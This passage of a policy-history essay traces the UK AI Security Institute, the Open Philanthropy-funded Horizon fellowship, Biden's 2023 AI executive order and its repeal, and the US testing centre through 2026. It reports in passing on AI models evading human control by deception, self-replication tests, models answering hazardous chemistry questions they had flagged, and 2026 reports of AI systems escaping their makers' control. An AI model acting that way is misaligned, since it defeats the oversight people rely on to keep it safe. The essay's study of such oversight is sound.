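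Such moves are open to objection even if nobody broke a rule. Sunak had decided against legislation, and Clifford had helped settle what the companies would volunteer instead. Anthropic and its competitors benefited from both decisions. If officials can expect a job from a company they deal with, the public has reason to wonder how hard they pressed it. The company also gains someone who knows how the government bargains. But there is no evidence that either man favoured Anthropic, and more than two years passed between the Bletchley negotiations and Clifford's move. People with knowledge of frontier AI also move from companies into government, as Leung did from OpenAI.

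In September 2026, less than a year after Sunak's appointment, Anthropic withheld its new models from the institute he had founded because the White House asked it to. This is evidence that these ties did not give Britain or Anthropic a private channel.

### Why the institute lasted

The institute had no law to keep it alive and few outside supporters with money at stake, the kind Patashnik's work would lead one to look for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an industry of testing firms that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and say it provides 12,500 jobs. That number comes from a government study of the whole market for checking AI systems, published in 2024 when the institute was a year old, so the institute probably had little to do with most of those jobs. The firms may become a useful lobby in time.

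The institute's usefulness to ministers explains more. At £66 million a year, it gave Sunak a lasting result from his summit and then fitted Starmer's policy, which was built around security and good relations with Washington. Burnham, who will chair the G20 in 2027, has found several uses for it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he offers its expertise to other countries and to the companies, and promises that it will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it is not clear how much of that will go to the institute.

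The institute's reputation made it more useful. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and a prime minister who closed the original would have had to justify the decision. But the White House interrupted the institute's work despite its reputation.

The people matter most in explaining why the institute kept its original concern with loss of control while the governments around it cared mainly about growth. They do not seem to have been necessary for its survival, since its staff more than doubled during the roughly two years de Zoete was out of government. When political attention returned, however, he and Burnikell were in a position to brief the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reported that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without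 human involvement much closer. Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control them (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham's quotation of his advisers is very direct evidence that they influenced how he described the problem, but it does not show why he took it up. Two months before the letter, he had promised at his party conference to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He told the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July, and a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. In Kingdon's terms, events opened a policy window and the institute had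 its account of the problem ready. The institute remains part of an ordinary government department, so a later prime minister who disliked its account could close it without asking Parliament.

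## Funded fellows and think tanks in Washington

Open Philanthropy was paying to place AI specialists in government in Washington before most politicians had shown much interest in frontier models, whereas members of the network in London entered government because a prime minister wanted them there. The foundation committed the money for its first group of fellows in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Kingdon's terms, it was preparing people as well as proposals before the policy window opened.

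### How a foundation can staff a government office

Congress has few technical specialists. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science, and a senator's technology aide often covers several other subjects. Offices therefore welcome specialists whose salaries someone else pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress on this basis since 1973, and TechCongress, a nonprofit, began doing the same with engineers and data scientists in 2016. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* introduces its sixteenth group, 15 fellows who advise on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and export controls.

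The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets executive agencies borrow people from state governments, universities and eligible nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The two organisations agree on who pays. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites the Act as covering fellows in Congress as well. That is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a federal agency does not mention the offices of senators and representatives, which host fellows under the ethics rules of each chamber. The distinction affects who oversees conflicts of interest, since federal law on such conflicts applies to people on loan to an agency, while the House and Senate supervise the fellows in their own offices.

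Open Philanthropy funded both fellows in government and think tanks outside it. Think tank researchers brief congressional staff, testify at hearings and sometimes take government jobs.

### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been an OpenAI contractor, was recruiting staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy were risky to hire, and that he had few training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to run a trial. Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their gifts through the foundation Good Ventures, whose *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records the first grant as $2,869,940,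 which went to individual fellows, some of their hosts and programme costs.

Open Philanthropy reported that the first hosts included a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the health department, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Zwetsloot then moved the programme into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

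Applicants for the 2027 group answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then approach the offices that interest them, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Each office decides whom to accept and directs the fellow's work. Horizon pays a base salary of $130,000 to fellows, at least $190,000 to senior fellows and $78,000 to junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks.

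The fellows' work varies widely. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Others studied how to audit AI tools for equity or surveyed Russian biotechnology. Fellows in Congress may also help draft bills and explain technical questions to members.

### What *Politico* reported

*Politico* brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that more than a dozen fellows, whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon, were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.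 Other current or former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

The think-tank grants were much larger than the first fellowship grant. CSET received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, which does extensive research for the American government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both. He had been CSET's founding director and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, received several grants,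 including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI.

*Politico* also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House. Alstott sent it to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, on 19 April 2023. It contained a detailed plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by requiring licences for them. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

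Licensing was the most ambitious proposal before Congress that year. In September Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. It would also expose companies to lawsuits over harm their models caused.

### The ethics charge and the replies

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit the funder. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask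 their ties to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

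Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while incubating the programme. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. RAND's spokesman said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings, and that Alstott had asked for discretion because his document was not final.

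The fellowship was never secret, since Horizon's website named the fellows and their hosts, and *Politico* learned of the OpenAI connection there. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, went beyond the evidence by telling *Fortune*'s readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. But a lobbyist or junior aide who dealt with a Horizon fellow might well not have known who paid the fellow's salary, so Skaggs's call for fuller disclosure was reasonable. It is harder to explain Alstott's request by saying that the document was a draft, because dozens of congressional staff already had it.

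The denial of any screening doesn't fit the programme's early documents. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the original call for applicants, described the aim as building a community around US policy and the foundation's "longtermism-motivated work". *Politico* found an August 2022 version that welcomed candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The documents show that the funder hoped to attract people who agreed with it, but they don't prove that anyone was rejected for disagreeing.

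Zwetsloot's account of Horizon's finances also needs qualification. In November 2023 he told the Chronicle that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders, and the magazine named the Maurice Amado Foundation as another. Granted AI, a website that compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures that year and $10,000 from the Amado foundation. The money has since become harder to trace. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money to a sponsoring charity and then recommend grants from it. The sponsor doesn't have to reveal who recommended which grant, so the money may have come from new supporters, old ones, or both.

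The claim that the fellows served AI companies' profits is the weakest part of the charge. Critics such as the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition because only a few rich companies could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Both effects are possible, since a start-up with a modest model would need no licence but might struggle to get one if it tried to catch up. But the argument is weak evidence of motive. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". The foundation was interested in the policy itself, and congressional offices ought to know about that too.

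Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that AAAS and TechCongress also send privately funded fellows to Congress. That fairly answers objections to outside money as such. Scientific societies sponsor many of the AAAS fellows in Congress, and those societies have views about research budgets. But Horizon began with one dominant donor, who had a definite view of what government should worry about and close ties to companies that Congress might regulate. The schemes have also become less separate, as Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of public filings.

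### What the placements produced

Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Schumer published their plan for AI legislation in May 2024. Three of the four had hosted Horizon fellows, though Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity. The plan asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, left most decisions about risk to Senate committees and did not propose licensing. It is hard to reconcile with the power that *Politico*'s headline implied the fellows had, or with the claim that the network had captured the Senate's AI agenda.

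The Blumenthal–Hawley framework looks like a more likely case of influence, because it matched a policy that Alstott, Matheny and Scharre supported and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow. His office would not tell *Politico* whether the fellow had helped with the framework. A simpler explanation is that the senators took the idea of licensing from Altman, who recommended it in May 2023 in testimony to the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Alstott's plan was circulating a month before that hearing, so it may have prepared some staff for the idea, but nobody has shown that it reached the two senators or changed their text.

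The clearest example of possible influence on legislation involves a think tank. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that this testimony and others' had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark suggests that he was already worried, so the testimony may have strengthened his view rather than created it. In April 2024 Romney and three colleagues from both parties proposed federal oversight of extreme risks from the largest models, and that December he introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review such models before release. The bill died within weeks, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

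Horizon's profiles of its fellows mention export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner found one former fellow whose work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported such controls, and another who had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had been involved. Many national security conservatives wanted these controls for their own reasons, so a fellow's presence in the office is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill.

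The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 passed no law on frontier AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that nearly two years later, a bipartisan group of representatives was still urging House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots" in a letter. Matheny claimed more success with the executive branch, including a role for RAND in President Biden's executive order. This suggests the network's expertise had more effect where one official could adopt a proposal than where hundreds of legislators had to agree.

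This is a hard test for a training programme, because most of its influence may come from improving an answer to a senator's question or talking an office out of a bad clause, and neither leaves much of a public record. Founders Pledge based *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, on interviews with fellows and others in Washington, and considered it too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

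### Horizon under the second Trump administration

Horizon's programme grew after Donald Trump returned to office, though his return could have ended it. Its founding donors were associated with Democratic causes, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, publicly attacked the foundation behind Horizon. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement from early 2026, reports that Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would train and place another 35 that year, its largest group so far.

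Horizon had built connections on the right before it needed them. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. In August 2026 it ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) promised participants meetings with administration officials.

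The administration also needed staff. Anthropic's Mythos model, unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had alarmed the White House that spring, and Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. Horizon responded with a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced people who could start quickly in executive branch offices. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains to applicants that some agencies with important duties under the order and memorandum have only a handful of people working on AI, so one more expert can make a noticeable difference. Horizon's critics had worried about fellows largely because they could have this kind of influence.

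Fellowship pay has also changed. In 2023 Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that high salaries might attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000 for the new fellowship, with senior fellows starting at $250,000. The ordinary civil service scale stops at about $200,000, so a senior fellow might have to take a large pay cut to stay in government.

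Most fellows have so far stayed in the field. Horizon told applicants for 2027 that over 90 per cent of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The figure combines think tank and government jobs. It also does not show how many alumni would have got such jobs without the fellowship, because Horizon selects people who already want these careers. These former fellows fit Haas's expectation that experts keep their influence by taking permanent posts. How they can use that influence depends on their employers, who in 2026 mostly wanted help with cyberattacks and competition with China.

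The administration has adopted a similar model with its Tech Force programme, which brings technologists into agencies for limited periods. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, would not rule out conflicts of interest in the programme's exchanges with private companies.

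## President Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

The best evidence that the network changed American policy is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked it 15 months later. A small federal testing office that opened in the same week still exists, though it has been renamed twice, and its budget is much the same.

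### How the White House wrote the order

Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, led the work. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, put him in charge of AI strategy. In spring 2023, when Reed was beginning to think the public was not worried enough about AI, he met with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticising social media. Reed also told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, and that it gave the president more to worry about.

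Reed worked with Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI. Buchanan had come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET's former head, Jason Matheny, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act while Matheny was working in the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Matheny left in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and his most useful contribution to the later order may have been hiring Buchanan.

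Before the order, on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test new models, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than anything then on sale. Eight more companies joined in September. The order later required companies to report on their testing and the security of their weights, but did not require them to keep the commitments.

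### What RAND contributed

Matheny was running RAND by the time the White House wrote the order. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that, a few days before Biden signed it, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting. It also reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesman described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, set out both accounts in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

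The two accounts are compatible, because a recommendation can arrive as draft text, which White House lawyers and several departments would then have rewritten. *Politico* also reported Matheny telling his staff that the National Security Council and the defence and homeland security departments had asked RAND for analyses of catastrophic risk. In that case officials sought out the experts, as Haas would expect, although some of the officials and experts had recently been colleagues.

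Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the White House must already have had a draft, so his testimony may have repeated ideas already in it. Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech. That is a poor description of its reporting rules, which gave officials no power to alter or block a model.

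RAND's leaders did not get everything they wanted. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, but the order did not include it. A president would have needed Congress to create such a system. The evidence that RAND influenced section 4 is still much stronger than any evidence linking Horizon's fellows to a bill, because RAND confirmed that it contributed. Without the drafts, it is impossible to say how much of the final wording came from RAND or what the White House would have written alone.

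### The reporting rules

The order's main duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", one of the network's oldest worries.

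Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how these were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. In the meantime, companies had to submit any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The taskforce's partner ARC Evals had been studying self-replication. The interim rule covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that ran none would have had no results to submit.

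The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents collect information from industry and direct production for national defence. Biden used only the power to collect information. Republicans objected that Congress had not written the law for peacetime oversight of software, and no court settled the question before the order ended.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties depended on amounts of computation.

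| What companies had to report | Size at which the duty began |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A cluster of linked computers in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second |

A cluster of the reportable size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of that speed, so about a month is more realistic. The reporting threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

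### Where the compute threshold came from

Researchers in the network had argued for years that computing power was the easiest part of AI to regulate. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. A developer can also calculate how much computation a model's training will use before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Earlier research had shown that models improve fairly predictably with more training computation. In July 2023, some of the network's researchers published a proposal for regulating frontier AI that discussed a compute threshold as a simple first filter.

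No public record shows who chose the threshold of 10^26 operations, though RAND's staff are plausible sources because they worked on section 4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was roughly five times higher and exempted every model then on sale. The July commitments had also set their threshold above existing models.

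Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in 2024 that thresholds like the order's 10^26 operations are a poor guide to risk because the relationship between computation and ability keeps changing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, by the time Trump revoked the order, a developer could have used about 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in the month Biden signed it. Biden's staff had partly anticipated this, since the order told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. A threshold is also better for deciding who must report than which models are dangerous, and the order used it mainly for reporting.

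Commerce began collecting information from companies in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not completed it when Biden left office. xAI's Grok 3, the first model widely believed to have passed 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, a month after the repeal. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order because the sponsors of California's SB 1047 had already put it into their bill.

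### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order could unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous virus. Biden's executive order required the White House science office to write a framework for screening DNA purchases and the customers who make them. Federal agencies would then require researchers with government grants to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

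Biosecurity specialists had wanted better screening long before ChatGPT, and the health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The order therefore closely fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates attach an existing proposal to a newly urgent problem. It also put more pressure on companies than a request would have, because suppliers that ignored the framework would lose customers. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework, and criticised its lack of enforcement. Screening had supporters who did not care about AI, which may explain why his administration wanted to keep some form of it.

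### The rest of the order

One of the order's eight guiding principles was safety and security. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, cites a Brookings finding that the order was the longest ever written. The entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

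Other groups had pressed for much of this. Labour unions wanted workers to have a say in how employers introduced AI, and the order endorsed collective bargaining as one way to get it. Civil rights organisations had campaigned against biased software in hiring, housing and policing. The order built on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in 2022. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the *Blueprint*, told *Politico* in October 2023 that the focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction" and feared it would push other concerns aside. That did not happen in the order, since a president directing dozens of agencies could give each group its own sections, whereas a two-day summit had to choose a main subject.

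### Why an order, and why it was easy to undo

Congress was not ready to legislate. Senators were still holding forums on AI, Republicans controlled the House, and for three weeks that October the House had no Speaker and could pass nothing. Biden could sign an executive order without Congress, but an order can direct only federal agencies, within powers that Congress has already granted. It cannot create a regulator or provide a budget, and the next president can cancel it. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, RAND staff warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

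The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Biden's coalition had probably made the order a more attractive target by including so much in it. A narrow rule about biological weapons and hacking would have been harder to describe in those terms, though Cruz also attacked the reporting requirements. The network's provisions had been included in a popular package and were repealed along with the rest of it.

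Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. It was one of 78 Biden measures he cancelled in Executive Order 14148, where it is listed at paragraph (ggg) (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he issued a second order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the new policy threatened efforts to stop the government from using discriminatory AI, such as face recognition that had led to wrongful arrests of Black men.

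Few organisations had a reason to defend the reporting rules. The rules were too new for an industry of auditors or testers to have formed around them, and the companies that filed the reports gained little from doing so.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute survived the repeal partly because Biden's order did not create it or mention such a body. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST, which would carry out several of the order's tasks. A new president could cancel those tasks without closing the institute.

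Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute in February 2024. One of her first projects was guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. By September, companies and trade groups were sending comments on the first draft, including *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) from SIIA, an association of nearly 400 information businesses.

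In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and had threatened to resign, because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano, an adviser to the British taskforce, had helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, and few people were better qualified to test frontier models. Commerce still appointed him in April. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) portrayed his appointment as the capture of a neutral agency.

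VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many employees objected. Their concern was reasonable, since NIST has little formal power and depends on companies and scientists trusting its neutrality. But some of the criticism misrepresented Christiano. An opinion article in The Daily Beast claimed that he saw the odds of AI wiping out humanity as a coin toss. In a 2023 post, he had estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 20 per cent chance that most people would die in that time.

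In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. That October, TIME reports, a national security memorandum from Biden assigned the institute to test frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. It tested models jointly with the British institute before their release, with about a tenth of the British institute's funding. The companies' agreements were voluntary, and the order's reporting rules gave the institute no power to demand access to a model.

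### A new name and a narrower purpose

Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the official explanation, a complaint about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. CAISI would still evaluate AI systems, and a NIST presentation (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

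That was largely true of the testing, but its purpose had narrowed. Under its present name, the office concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also compares American systems with those of rival countries, looks for hidden flaws in foreign models, and opposes "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list does not include loss of human control, which Biden's order had named. The British institute made a similar name change but kept that subject.

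The centre took its latest name after an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Its work has changed less than the terminology. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI, developed it with the centre and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

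### Testing returns in 2026

In spring 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived federal interest in AI testing. The White House prepared an order on AI and cybersecurity, but on 21 May Trump postponed signing it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had spoken to him in the hours before. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

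Trump signed a softer version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for 30 days before release so officials can check them for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Merve Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes it as on its face a cybersecurity measure, which also sets up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the delay and the weaker wording showed how much influence technology executives had over the White House. Trump's order requires nothing from companies, whereas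 Biden's had required them to submit reports, though not to give the government access to their models.

The new order has the same legal weakness as the old one. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained on the day Trump signed it that presidents had "built up and torn down" protections several times since 2023. In late June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the testing office into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Committee approval is an early stage, and the office still depends on the commerce secretary's support and on annual budgets.

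Those budgets have been small under both presidents. Fortune (2026) reports that lawmakers provided up to $10 million to set up Biden's institute and, in January 2026, up to $10 million to expand Trump's version. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, considered the centre underfunded compared with foreign counterparts. Leadership has also been unstable, and in April the administration hired and dismissed one director within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

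By November NIST's head was also acting as the centre's director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials who said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might soften test results to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The story also says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's publications page lists an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. Many of the centre's recent public assessments, however, concern Chinese systems, so they give Americans little information about the models most of them use.

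The centre cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release, but other parts of the government have used harsher powers. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The Commerce Department later restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Some observers suspected that the dispute with the Pentagon had contributed to the decision, which allies of the administration denied. A rule that applied to every developer above a published threshold would have given observers less reason to suspect this.

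In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and later asked his science advisers for a report on risks. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were complying with the pact. Biden's White House had relied on similar promises in July 2023, but within about three months it added a legal duty to report.

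## California's SB 1047

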